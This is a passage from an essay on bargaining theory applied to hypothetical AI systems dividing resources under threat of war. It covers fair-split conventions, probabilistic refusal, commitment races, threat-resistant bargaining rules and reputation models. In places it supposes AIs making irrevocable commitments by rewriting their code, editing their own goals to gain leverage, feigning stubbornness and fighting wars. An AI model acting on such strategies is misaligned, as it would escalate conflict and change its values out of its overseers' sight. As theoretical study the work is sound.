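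A sceptic in the same discussion expected that a superintelligence would not need humans to teach it the best bargaining mathematics. That is probably true, but in case 1 the mathematics alone leaves 19 equilibria, and the AI would still need to know which of them other AIs have learned to expect. Language models may already be learning such expectations from human writing, whether or not anyone intends it.

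### Conventions within the limits of power

A defender of the power view can accept most of this and reply that a convention can only select among divisions that both sides prefer to their fallbacks. This is right for case 2. Even if everyone there has always divided things equally, and A knows that B confidently expects 50 units, A will do better by fighting than by accepting an equal split. Convention can then only decide where A's share falls between 64 and 84, where 74/26, 75/25 or 80/20 might stand out.

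In case 1, the same reply doesn't change the equal split. A is stronger, but if it expects B to insist on half, its best reply is to ask for half too. Someone who thinks A will get more has to explain why both sides would expect B to give way, and the fallbacks alone don't explain that.

Still, the equal split is fragile in case 1. A should ask for 58 if more than a fifth of the Bs would settle for 42, so the convention holds only if A is at least 80% sure that B will insist on half. A long record of equal splits between unequal AIs could make A that confident, but 50/50 being a round number probably wouldn't be enough.

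Nor does conceding case 2 mean conceding every case in which one side is much stronger. If A wins with probability $p$ and the war destroys $d$ units, the equal split is within the range whenever

$$p\,(100-d) \le 50$$

With an 80% chance of victory, this requires a war that destroys at least 37.5 units, instead of the 20 in case 2. With a 95% chance, it requires about 47. And if the war would destroy half of everything, even an AI certain to win would gain nothing by fighting instead of accepting an equal split.

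## The view that refusing unfair terms is itself good strategy

In case 1, A will settle for an equal split only if it expects B to insist on half. B could create that expectation without a convention by adopting a policy of refusing less than half and letting A find out about it. If A knows that B will refuse greedy demands, it has no reason to make them, so even a purely selfish B may do well to insist on a fair share.

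The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, argued for this view with a four-round game. In each round, two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each program can read the other's code, which lets them make binding agreements. They earn 12 points each if both cooperate throughout and 8 each if both defect throughout.

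Suppose the second program insists on defecting in one round while the first cooperates in all four. The first would get 9 points and the second 14. Nine is better than eight, but Yudkowsky thought the first program should refuse. If it accepted, every program that could read its code would offer it 9 points instead of 12.

Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, compares only the effects of each option at the moment of choosing. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of $10 and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing, this theory recommends accepting a single dollar. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, contrasted it with logical decision theory, in which an agent also takes into account that others may have predicted its decision. If the proposer has worked out how the responder would answer each offer, those answers affect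 which offer the proposer makes. (People often turn down low offers in this game too.)

### How often to refuse

Refusing every unfair offer would be reckless, because two AIs whose ideas of a fair share differed by a single unit would go to war. Yudkowsky's compromise was to accept less than one's fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. In the four-round game, the first program could accept a deal that gave it 10 points and its rival 11, but it should refuse one that gave it 11 and its rival 13, even though it would get one more point than in the first deal.

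A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested deciding by random draw whether to accept unfair terms. If the rival insists on 13 points for itself and 11 for the first program, the first program accepts with probability 0.8 and otherwise defects throughout. The rival's expected score is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as under a fair deal.

The same calculation works for any fallbacks. Let $f_A$ be A's fallback, $F$ the share that B considers fair for A, and $D$ a larger share that A demands. If B accepts with probability $p$, A can expect $pD+(1-p)f_A$. This is no more than $F$ as long as

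$$p \le \frac{F-f_A}{D-f_A}$$

B should stay slightly below this limit, so that A loses a little by demanding too much.

| Fallbacks (A, B) | Fair share for A, in B's view | A's demand | Limit on B's probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 48, 32 (case 1) | 50 | 60 | 0.17 |
| 48, 32 (case 1) | 58 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 64, 16 (case 2) | 50 | 80 | none low enough |
| 64, 16 (case 2) | 74 | 80 | 0.63 |

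With no fallbacks, B can accept A's demand for 60 up to five times in six, as in the worked example in *Probabilistic Negotiation*. In case 1, B can accept it at most 2 times in 12. A would gain 12 units over war if B agreed and loses only 2 by fighting instead of taking half, so B has to refuse very often to offset A's possible gain.

In case 2, no probability of refusal can get B an equal split, because A prefers war to one. Refusal can still protect B within the range that both sides prefer to war. If B thinks 74/26 is fair, it can make a demand for 80 unprofitable by accepting it less than 63% of the time. A comment under *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes the extreme case of a side with no power to punish. Refusal can't help such a side, and any fairness toward it would have to come from the stronger side's own values.

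### What refusal costs

Suppose A demands 60 in case 1 anyway, perhaps because it sincerely believes in dividing in proportion to strength. B accepts one time in six, and they fight the other five times. A can expect 50 units and B about 33, although B could have had 40 by agreeing. On average, B's policy wastes almost 17 of the 20 units that peace would have saved.

Whether this policy benefits B depends on how A responds. Suppose some As demand 60 whatever B does, while the rest ask for 50 once they see that demanding more won't gain them anything. When B can't tell which kind it faces, it does better with the policy than by always accepting 60 if more than 40% of As are the kind that lower their demand.

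Whether refusing unfair terms works for B also depends on what other Bs do. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few "doves", who usually accept low offers, can make it profitable to give everyone low offers. Suppose responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 0.7. A proposer who offers $3 can expect $4.90, which is less than the $5 it would keep from an even split, so it should offer $5. But if more than 1 in 14 responders are doves who accept $3 with probability 0.9, the proposer should offer $3. Strong fallbacks make the problem worse. In case 1, if more than a sixth of the Bs always accept 40 units and A can't tell which ones they are, A should demand 60 even if every other B always refuses. With no fallbacks, more than five sixths of the Bs would have to accept 40 before A should demand 60.

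In the 2013 discussion, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful method, in which each side gets the share that the other side thinks is fair for it. If A believes in 60/40 and B believes in 50/50, A gets 50, B gets 40, and the remaining 10 units go unused. B does better than it would by risking war, and A does no worse. But if A said that 67/33 was fair, A would still get 50 and B would get only 33. Because A's own share doesn't depend on its claim, A would make an extreme claim if it had even the slightest wish to hurt B. Returning to a mild version of Yudkowsky's rule would solve this, by making A lose a little for each extra unit it claims.

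Any method that wastes something also gives both sides a reason to reopen the talks. Readers of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), which defends probabilistic refusal, worked out how a rival could exploit this. In case 1, A could demand 60 and, if B refused, ask for 50. A would then get almost 52 units on average, more than if it had asked for 50 at once. B could declare that a refusal ends the talks for good, but sometimes a rival has an honest reason to come back, such as learning that its fallback is worse than it thought. One suggestion was to reject all opening offers and save the random draw for what is plainly the other side's final offer. That seems sensible, though a rival can pretend that an offer is final.

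B must also be able to see what A is asking for, which may be hard if the terms are spread through a successor's code. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder who observes a claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Some conflict occurs even though the players know each other's preferences perfectly, and the risk of conflict rises as the responder's information becomes less accurate. If the players meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both see the same signal of what was claimed, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it.

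Refusing also puts little pressure on A if A can easily find another partner. If a third AI is equally useful to A and would accept 40 units, A loses nothing when B refuses that offer.

### Where the fair share comes from

B can't refuse an unfair share without some idea of a fair one. Yudkowsky assumed that such an idea was available, and called it "magical". *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a mathematical version of his proposal, likewise begins by assigning each player a set of outcomes that the player regards as fair. A lot depends on what the players regard as fair. In case 1, B can accept a demand for 60 five times as often if it thinks that A deserves 58 rather than 50.

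Yudkowsky argued that if B decides it deserves nearly everything, the other side can refuse as well. If a responder is designed to reject anything below $9 out of $10, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so the responder can expect no more than about $5. If everyone behaves like this, no agent gains by claiming more than the others think it deserves.

But the same policy would protect a very unequal standard. If both sides in case 1 thought 67/33 was fair, A could enforce it against a B that demanded 40 by accepting that demand at most one time in eight. Refusal strengthens whatever standard the two sides already share, much as expectations do in Schelling's account, but it doesn't help them choose one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had derived a solution from first principles. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision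 theory*, sees no strong reason to expect AIs to bargain similarly enough to make compatible demands.

### Racing to commit first

If B can gain by being known to be stubborn, so can A, and each may try to establish that reputation first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their present situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment that is already in place, so its rivals gain by committing before it does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, much like the player who leaves first through Schelling's turnstile.

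In a race of this kind, an agent is first if it commits before it learns of its rival's commitment, regardless of clock time. An agent may reason about a rival it has never met, which creates pressure to commit early in its own thinking, when it knows least. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they become locked in a war, although each only wanted to protect itself.

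Kokotajlo argued that even a superintelligence could make this mistake, because it might have made the commitment before it was wise enough to see the danger. He also thought that AIs could make irrevocable commitments more easily than people can, by altering their code. But he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

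Probabilistic refusal removes much of the reward for committing first. If A commits to demanding 67 in case 1, B can accept with a probability just below 2/19, or about 0.1. A then expects slightly less than 50 units, however early it made the commitment. This works only if B treats a program designed to be stubborn differently from a natural obstacle. Yudkowsky noted that nobody should reject a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. In the discussion of Samin's post, Dai asked about a boulder rolling toward a car. The driver should obviously swerve, but if someone pushed the boulder because drivers swerve, swerving will bring more boulders. A therefore has a reason to make its stubbornness look like an accident of its training, and B may not be able to tell the difference.

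A deeper difficulty is that A and B are in much the same position. Each wants a policy that stays fixed whatever the other demands or refuses, so that the other has to adapt. An agent can try to avoid hasty commitments by choosing a complete policy in advance, with a response to everything it might later learn. Decision theorists call this updatelessness. DiGiovanni argues that it helps with contingencies an agent would otherwise have overlooked, but that each side would still prefer to be the one that doesn't adapt.

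The potential victims of threats might break the tie by cooperating with one another, although other asymmetries might favour those who make the threats. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argued that an AI could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but kept the much more modest claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

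### Telling a threat from a fallback

Someone who stopped paying a mortgage because the bank had "threatened" to repossess the house would soon regret it. A reader of Samin's post pointed out that the bank isn't making a threat in the relevant sense, since repossessing the house is in its own interest once the payments stop. Samin agreed, as long as nobody had given the bank that interest in order to influence the borrower. *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows why the distinction matters, since giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas striking an ordinary bargain doesn't encourage anyone to do harm.

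On this test, fighting is an ordinary fallback for A in case 2, because A does better by fighting than by taking half. In case 1, A does worse by fighting, so a vow to fight unless it gets 58 looks like a threat when B has offered half. This supports the advice that B should hold out for an equal split in case 1 but not in case 2.

B's own refusal also looks like a threat. When A demands 60, B loses 8 units by fighting, and would fight only because the policy influences A. One participant in the 2013 discussion described Yudkowsky's penalties as blackmail, though of a kind worth giving in to because one loses so little by complying. A defender can reply that B's refusal only brings A back down to its fair share, whereas A's vow would push B below its own. That difference is real, but it depends on the two sides already having a standard of fairness.

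### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, has tried to separate threats from fallbacks mathematically. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* starts from the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, a rule for two sides that measure everything in a common currency and can pay each other. Each side names the strategy it would follow if the talks failed, and the two strategies together determine the disagreement payoffs. The sides then do whatever produces the largest total and split the surplus equally.

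As in the war example, when the surplus is divided equally, a side gains as much by lowering the other's disagreement payoff as by raising its own. Each side therefore names the strategy that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. A side that can do $1,000 of harm to the other at no cost to itself gains $500 from that ability, even if it never uses it.

Diffractor's kinder fallback keeps the equal division of the surplus but changes how the sides set the disagreement payoffs. Their strategies must now form an equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. A side can no longer improve its terms by naming a harmful strategy it would not want to carry out.

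A small game shows the difference. Suppose that B chooses one of three actions, and that all A can do is pay B.

| B's action | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 40 | 30 |
| Help A | 80 | 20 |
| Sabotage A | 0 | 28 |

Helping A produces the largest total, 100 units, so under either rule B helps and A pays it. Under the CoCo value, B names sabotage as its fallback, because sabotage would put it 28 units ahead of A, while working alone would leave it 10 behind. The surplus is 72, so B gets 64 units and A gets 36. Under the kinder fallback, B would work alone if the talks failed. The surplus is then 30, so B gets 45 and A gets 55. Being able to sabotage A is worth 19 units to B under the CoCo value and nothing under the kinder fallback.

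The kinder fallback is sensitive to small changes in preferences, though. If sabotage were worth 31 units to B instead of 28, B would sincerely prefer it when there was no deal, and B's payoff would jump from 45 to 65.5. A reader of Diffractor's post noted that agents would therefore have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. An AI that could edit its own goals might give itself a slight taste for sabotage. The same reader questioned whether harm is an empty threat just because B wouldn't enjoy it. B can choose any policy in advance, and the one that benefits it most may be to do harm if the talks fail. Diffractor also noted that many games have more than one equilibrium, with no principled way to choose one as the fallback, and that the method is hard to extend beyond two players.

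In September 2022 Diffractor introduced the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction). In a game like this one, where only B has a choice of actions, A gives B just enough to match the most B could get on its own. B ends up with 30 units and A with 70. If sabotage were worth 31 to B, the result would be 31 and 69, so a small change in B's preferences no longer has a large effect. Diffractor proved that, for one-sided games like this, no other rule meets five conditions, one of which is that being able to destroy the other side's payoff at no loss to oneself must not change the result.

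When both sides have choices, the ROSE value is the average of two imaginary games, with a different side moving first in each. The first mover expects the other side to do whatever is best for itself, and gives it the least that will secure its help. The other side then proposes a plan that produces the largest possible total, guarantees the first mover what it would have had anyway, and keeps the rest. In simple haggling over a price, this gives the midpoint between the two parties' limits. In the war example, it gives a 58/42 split in case 1 and 74/26 in case 2. The ROSE value resists threats but still reflects power, so it does not support an equal split between unequal sides.

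The ROSE rule can also look harsh. One reader considered a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. The ROSE price is about one cent, so the baker would need to agree on a price before buying the flour. Diffractor had other reservations. The rule can pick out several points in one bargaining problem, and Diffractor had not derived it from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. It also does not stop every threat. Under the rule, a side gains nothing from being able to destroy the other's payoff whatever the other does, but it can still get better terms by threatening damage only if the other refuses to cooperate. The device that B might build in case 2 seems to be a conditional threat of this kind, since it would destroy half of A's winnings in a war but do nothing unless A fights.

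## Whether strategic reasoning alone fixes the split

Two AIs would not need to adopt the rules Diffractor proposes if selfish play led to a single division, because each could work out that division and expect the other to do the same. But the plain Nash demand game has 19 stable divisions in case 1. Since the 1950s, game theorists have looked for fuller accounts of bargaining that leave only one. Several of these accounts do, but in case 1 some of them give 58/42 and others 50/50.

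### Slight doubt about the total

The mathematician John Nash, who devised the demand game, proposed the first solution in 1953. In the plain game, both sides know exactly how much there is to divide, so A can safely ask for everything that B leaves. Nash assumed instead that they share a slight uncertainty about the total, a change game theorists call smoothing the game. Demands that add up to about 100 may then be incompatible, and each extra unit a side asks for raises the risk of war.

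Suppose A and B in case 1 are both about to ask for 50, and one more unit would add ten percentage points to the risk of war. A war would cost A only 2 units, so the extra risk costs it 0.2 and asking for 51 is worthwhile. A war would cost B 18 units, so the same risk costs it 1.8, and B does better to ask for less. The pressures balance only where both sides would lose equally from a war. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two demands, $P$ the probability that they are compatible, and $h$ the amount by which one more unit lowers $P$. Neither side wants to change its demand when

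$$(x-48)\,h = P \quad\text{and}\quad (y-32)\,h = P$$

so the two gains over war must be equal, which gives 58/42. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, sketch the general proof. As the doubt shrinks, every equilibrium that leaves some chance of a deal approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which is 74/26 in case 2.

The result depends on both sides seeing the same risk. If A thought an extra unit added only half as much risk as B thought it did, A would hold out for about twice B's gain and get roughly 61 units. Two AIs with the same data might well agree on such an estimate. A stronger assumption is that a failed demand means immediate war, with no second round. Binmore and colleagues follow Schelling in doubting that people can often commit themselves like this, though Kokotajlo argued that AIs might find it easier.

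Harsanyi defended the same division without assuming any uncertainty about the total. Suppose A demands 60 in case 1 and B demands 50. By holding out, A could gain 10 units if B gives way or lose 2 if neither does. B could also gain 10, but it could lose 8. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the side with more to lose relative to its possible gain should concede. Here that side is B. A series of such concessions ends at 58/42. Zeuthen's principle is plausible, but it is an extra assumption about what rational players do, because A giving way to B would also be an equilibrium.

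### Taking turns to make offers

People who haggle can usually make counteroffers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two sides who take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Neither is bound by its earlier offers, and there is no deadline.

Osborne (2018) builds the model up from simpler games in the lecture slides *ECO2030*. In the ultimatum game, A makes the only offer and takes everything. If B can refuse and make the last offer, and delay doesn't reduce the value of what they are dividing, B takes everything. If a unit in the next round is instead worth only $\delta$ units today, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1, A has to offer B a fraction $\delta$ of the total, which is just enough that B gains nothing by waiting.

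Without a last round, the same reasoning applies at every step. Let $x$ be the fraction that goes to whichever side is proposing. A side that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later and gets $x$, which is worth $\delta x$ today. The current proposer therefore offers exactly $\delta x$ and keeps the rest:

$$x = 1-\delta x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9 the first proposer gets 52.6 of the 100 units, and with $\delta$ at 0.99 it gets 50.25. The split approaches 50/50 as both sides become more patient. Rubinstein proved that these splits come from the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which neither side relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came. The two sides agree on the first offer, but how much each would lose from a delay determines the terms.

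This is the best strategic argument for an equal split, since it doesn't depend on fairness, custom or round numbers. But it requires equal patience. If the two sides discount the future at different rates and can exchange offers quickly, their shares are inversely proportional to those rates. If A loses 1% of the value of a deal for each month of delay and B loses 2%, A would get two thirds. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has a lot to lose by waiting, even if it would win a war today.

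Rubinstein also considered sides that each lose a fixed amount per round, which produces much more extreme results. If A loses even slightly less per round than B and makes the first offer, A gets everything. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, object that a marginal feature, the small loss from waiting for one's turn, completely determines the outcome. The timetable also matters. If two equally patient sides differ only in that B takes twice as long to make a counter-offer, A gets about two thirds, however fast both of them are.

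The uniqueness of the equilibrium is also "a fragile result", as Crawford (2013) puts it in *Behavioural Economics*. Binmore and colleagues give an example in which two people can divide a dollar only into whole cents. If $\delta$ is above 0.99, so that another round costs less than a cent, every possible division is an equilibrium again. They think this is rarely a problem in practice, because people can usually divide things into units worth less than what they would lose in the shortest delay they notice. AIs that exchanged thousands of offers a second might be an exception, since they would lose almost nothing by waiting another round. With a third bargainer, uniqueness can fail even if a round of delay destroys half the value. The economist Avner Shaked showed this with a game in which three players take turns making proposals and all must agree, where any division can be an equilibrium.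 By this reasoning, the three AIs that divide space 50/25/25 in the AI Futures Project's scenario could have settled on almost any other division.

### When the option to fight matters

The basic model of alternating offers does not include war. If war is added as an outside option, a side that has just refused an offer can either make a counter-offer or break off the talks and fight.

In case 1, A's threat to fight unless it gets 58 units isn't credible once B has offered 50, so B can ignore it. In case 2, A would fight if B offered only 50, so B has to offer the 64 units that A could get by fighting. B has no reason to offer more, since A can do no better elsewhere. When both sides are very patient, the model gives a 50/50 split in case 1 and a 64/36 split in case 2.

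This is the outside-option principle. An option affects the deal only if it is better than what its holder would get anyway, and then it sets a minimum on what the holder gets. In the running example, military strength makes no difference when A's chance of winning is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Above 62.5%, A gets exactly what it could have won by force. In case 2 the weaker side therefore gets the whole surplus of 20 units, rather than the 10 it would get if the surplus were divided equally.

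The outside-option principle also changes the value of weapons such as B's device for destroying half of A's winnings. If the sides divided the surplus equally, the device would raise B's share in case 1 from 42 to 54. Under the outside-option principle, it would add nothing in that case, because A would not fight even without it. In case 2, it would still add 14 units to B's share, because A would no longer gain by fighting and would have to settle for half.

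Economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs without asking whether anyone would take them. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested that practice against the outside-option principle in the laboratory, and the principle did well by comparison. The result supports the 50/50 reading of case 1 for people who bargain in turns and leave only by choice, but a war between two AIs might not start by choice.

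### Which kind of failure a war would be

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled two reasons for bargainers to settle, impatience and the fear that talks will break down. The outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution in both models, but the disagreement payoffs are what each side gets during a deadlock in the first model and what each gets after a breakdown in the second.

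So if every refused offer carries a small risk of war by accident, the fallbacks of 48 and 32 count in full and case 1 ends at 58/42. When both motives are present, the result lies in between. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which accidents happen and $\rho$ the rate at which both sides discount the future. A's share in case 1 is then

$$50 + 8\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

or 54 units if the two rates are equal. The same formula with 24 in place of 8 applies to case 2, except that A never gets less than 64 as long as it can also choose to fight.

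An armed standoff between AIs might well carry such a risk, because one system could misread the other's manoeuvres or a third party could attack while they talked. But two systems that could monitor each other closely and refrain from attacking would be closer to the outside-option model. Strength therefore matters more when the sides have less control over whether war breaks out.

The split also depends on what each AI gets during a deadlock. The 50/50 result assumes that neither gains anything until they agree, but two AIs would probably go on using the resources they already had. In wage bargaining, the relevant payoffs are likewise what the firm and the workers receive during a strike. If A's current holdings were worth 50 units to it for as long as the talks continued, and B's were worth 30, the deal would be 60/40. The terms would then depend on the resources each AI already controlled,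 not on the odds of a war.

The outside-option model also assumes that a side must hear a counter-offer before it can leave, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for one. In case 2, A could demand 74 units and attack as soon as B refused. The threat is credible if both sides expect further talks to get A only 64 units, and a bluff if they expect A to get more. Shaked analysed a game with this kind of exit and found some equilibria in which the threat is credible and others in which it is not.

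A war that either side can start makes the problem worse. In *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, Ponsati and Sakovics (1998) allowed both sides to leave after any refusal and found a continuum of equilibria, some with long delays, even if leaving yields nothing. Mutual suspicion can produce this result if both sides must decide simultaneously. If A expects B to attack after a refusal, A loses nothing by attacking too, and vice versa. Each offer then becomes an ultimatum. In case 1, A could claim 68 units if it made the offer, and B could claim 52 if B did. Lesser hostilities can have a similar effect. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the sides play a game between offers, and patient players can face several equilibria, including some in which fully rational players delay agreement.

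### Imitating a bargainer who won't give way

All these models assume that each side knows the other to be rational. Abreu and Gul added a small chance that a bargainer is stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and refuses anything less. This gives a rational bargainer a reason to pretend to be stubborn. If rational bargainers never pretended, the other side would assume that anyone who held out was stubborn, and would give in.

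Suppose that B in case 1 has a 1% chance of being a sincere equal-splitter who insists on 50, and A has a 1% chance of being a type that insists on 60. Both are equally patient, and for now neither can start a war. They make these demands and wait for the other to give in. A would get 50 by conceding at once, so by waiting it loses interest on 50 units for a possible gain of 10. B would get 40 by conceding, so it loses interest on only 40 for the same possible gain. In equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. B must therefore concede at five times the discount rate, and A at four times.

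As time passes without a concession, each side looks more likely to be truly stubborn. B's reputation grows faster, because a B that was pretending would probably have given in by now. But the two reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment, since a rational player would concede as soon as it was sure that the other never would. A can catch up only by sometimes conceding at the very start, which makes an A that does hold out look more serious. With a chance $z$ of stubbornness on each side, the probability that A gives in immediately is

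$$1-z^{1/5}$$

or about 60% when $z$ is 1%. When $z$ is one in a million, it is about 94%. On average, a rational A that demands 60 gets no more than the 50 it could have had by asking for half.

Even a few sincere equal-splitters can affect how everyone bargains, because every other B can pass for one of them. A can overcome their influence if it is sufficiently more patient than B. If A discounts the future at half B's rate, B gives in at the start with a probability of about 82% when $z$ is 1%. In this example, A gains the advantage once its discount rate is below four fifths of B's.

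Abreu and Gul proved a more general result for two sides whose stubborn types are rare and make a wide range of demands. Delay disappears, and each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so equally patient sides get half each. This split agrees with Rubinstein's model but no longer depends on who replies faster, as long as both sides can make frequent offers. If the range of stubborn demands is narrow, delay can waste much of the value. For example, when the only stubborn types on either side insist on 60 of 100 units, two equally placed rational players expect 40 units each and lose the other 20 to delay.

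It's also possible that only one side might be stubborn. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that a player known to be rational gives in almost immediately to one who might be stubborn, however patient the rational player is. This could matter if one AI's code were easier to read than the other's. If the readable AI had proved it was rational, only its opaque rival could pretend to be stubborn. If both were fully transparent, only an AI that really was stubborn would benefit from a reputation for stubbornness.

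*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory by including some stubborn players with fixed demands, and the subjects copied those demands. Real stubbornness may also persist among bargainers who learn or evolve. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi found in 2003 that evolution need not eliminate stubborn types if working out a rational strategy lowers a bargainer's payoff even slightly.

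But reputation doesn't always favour moderate demands. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) studied sides that can act against each other while they bargain. With a rich enough set of rare stubborn types, the outcome comes close to the one predicted by another of Nash's theories, from 1953. For sides with linear utilities that can pay each other, that outcome is the CoCo value. In the earlier sabotage example, B would get 64 of the 100 units, because it could imitate a type that kept sabotaging A until A paid.

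### When leaving calls the bluff

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, showed that a rational player stops imitating a stubborn one if the other side would do better by opting out than by accepting the stubborn demand. The demand would drive the other side away, so the rational player reveals that it is rational as soon as it can.

In case 2, an equal-splitter that insisted on 50 would end up in a war, so no rational B would pretend to be one. In case 1, A prefers an equal split to war, so B can still gain by pretending to be an equal-splitter. The option of war rules out the most extreme pretenses in case 1. A can't profit from insisting on 70, because B would rather fight for 32 than accept 30, but A can still pretend to be a type that insists on 60.

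*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested the theory with 392 students in Norway and Denmark. Pairs took turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10% each round. In some sessions, each player had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always insisted on 70%. In half of the main treatments, players could also leave, which gave each side a third of the sum. Since that was more than the 30% they could get from a robot, nobody should have copied the robots when players could leave.

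Without the option, 45% of opening demands by human players were for exactly 70%, and with it, only 13% were. But in sessions without robots, demands for more than two thirds were about equally rare with the option (10%) and without it (11%), although some players in the pool seemed genuinely stubborn. The researchers suggest that players copied a stubborn type only when they all knew what that type would demand. AIs that sincerely insist on an equal split would therefore have more influence if everybody knew about them, and a demand for half is easier to recognise than one for 57%.

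Players also lost more from walkouts than the theory predicts. In pairs of human players, 16% to 18% of games ended with the responder walking out immediately, sometimes when the offer was worth more than a third, so the option to leave didn't make bargaining more efficient overall. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of getting less than the other player. A purely strategic AI would not share that dislike, but one trained on human behaviour might.

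### Agreeing on how to bargain

The table shows how much the predictions depend on the procedure, even when both sides are fully rational and know each other's fallbacks. In the rows with alternating offers, neither side gets anything during a deadlock, and offers follow each other quickly.

| How the sides bargain | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One final demand each, with slight doubt about the total | 58/42 | 74/26 |
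| Alternating offers, war only by accident | 58/42 | 74/26 |
| Alternating offers, war only by choice, equal patience | 50/50 | 64/36 |
| Alternating offers, war only by choice, A discounts at half B's rate | 67/33 | 67/33 |
| Alternating offers, both can attack at once after any refusal | A gets 48 to 68 | A gets 64 to 84 |

Strategic reasoning favours equal shares in case 1 if war is a deliberate choice and the sides are equally patient. It favours the stronger side if talks can collapse into war or if bargaining ends with a single pair of demands. No procedure in the table gives an equal split in case 2. Where both sides can attack at once, the outcome has to depend on shared expectations, which leaves as much room for convention as the plain demand game did.

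Other procedures lead to other rules. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) designed one in which each side proposes a deal and claims how good it is for everyone. If the proposals differ, the one with the largest total claim goes to a vote, and a side can reject the deal and receive the claimed value instead, which discourages exaggeration. In equilibrium the sides choose a deal that Peitler and Schlag's equal-weight rule would favour if disagreement were the worst available outcome. With linear utilities, that rule again produces a tie, this time between all the efficient divisions that both sides prefer to war, so the procedure does not determine the split.

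Two AIs would therefore have to settle how to bargain before strategic reasoning could determine the terms, and the choice of procedure would matter to both. In case 1, a single round of final demands would give A 8 units more than alternating offers would, and B 8 units less. In case 2, the difference is 10 units. An AI that could impose its preferred procedure would already have much of what it wanted from the bargaining. If neither could, they would face the same problem in choosing a procedure as they did in dividing the shares.

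## Equal shares of what: rival fairness rules and what happens when they clash

In the war over 100 units, A and B both measure success by counting units, so an equal split can only mean 50 each. Two AIs with different goals might have no common measure. The zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as Roth and Malouf (1982) explain in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If we doubled every number in B's utility function, or added 1,000 to each, the function would still describe the same preferences.

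Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is the number of units it gets, while B's is the square root of its units. A rule that gives them equal utility would give A 9.5 units and B 90.5. Multiplying B's utility by ten doesn't change what B wants, but the same rule would then give A 61.8 units and B 38.2.

Some other meanings of equality don't depend on the choice of unit, but they disagree with one another:

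| Rule | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 |
| Equal fractions of each side's best outcome | 62 | 38 |
| Largest product of the two gains (Nash bargaining solution) | 67 | 33 |
| Equal weights, after rescaling each utility to run from 0 to 1 | 75 | 25 |

In the second row, both sides get 62% of their best possible utility, A from 62 units and B from only 38, because B gets most of its satisfaction from the first few units. In the last row, the successor moves units to A until one more would be worth as much to B as to A, which happens only when B is down to 25. Even equal resources are ambiguous if there is more than one kind. If A mostly needs metal and B mostly needs energy, giving each side half of the metal and half of the energy would leave both wanting to trade.

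These differences don't appear in the running example because A and B value every unit equally. In case 1, equal gains, equal fractions of the largest possible gain, and the Nash solution all give a 58/42 split.

### Why rescaling doesn't settle it

One appealing rule is to put the two utility functions on a common scale and weight them equally. In 2020, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defended giving both functions the same variance, so that they vary equally widely across the possible outcomes. They showed that, under strong assumptions about how little anyone knows in advance, equal variance makes each side equally likely to change which option wins.

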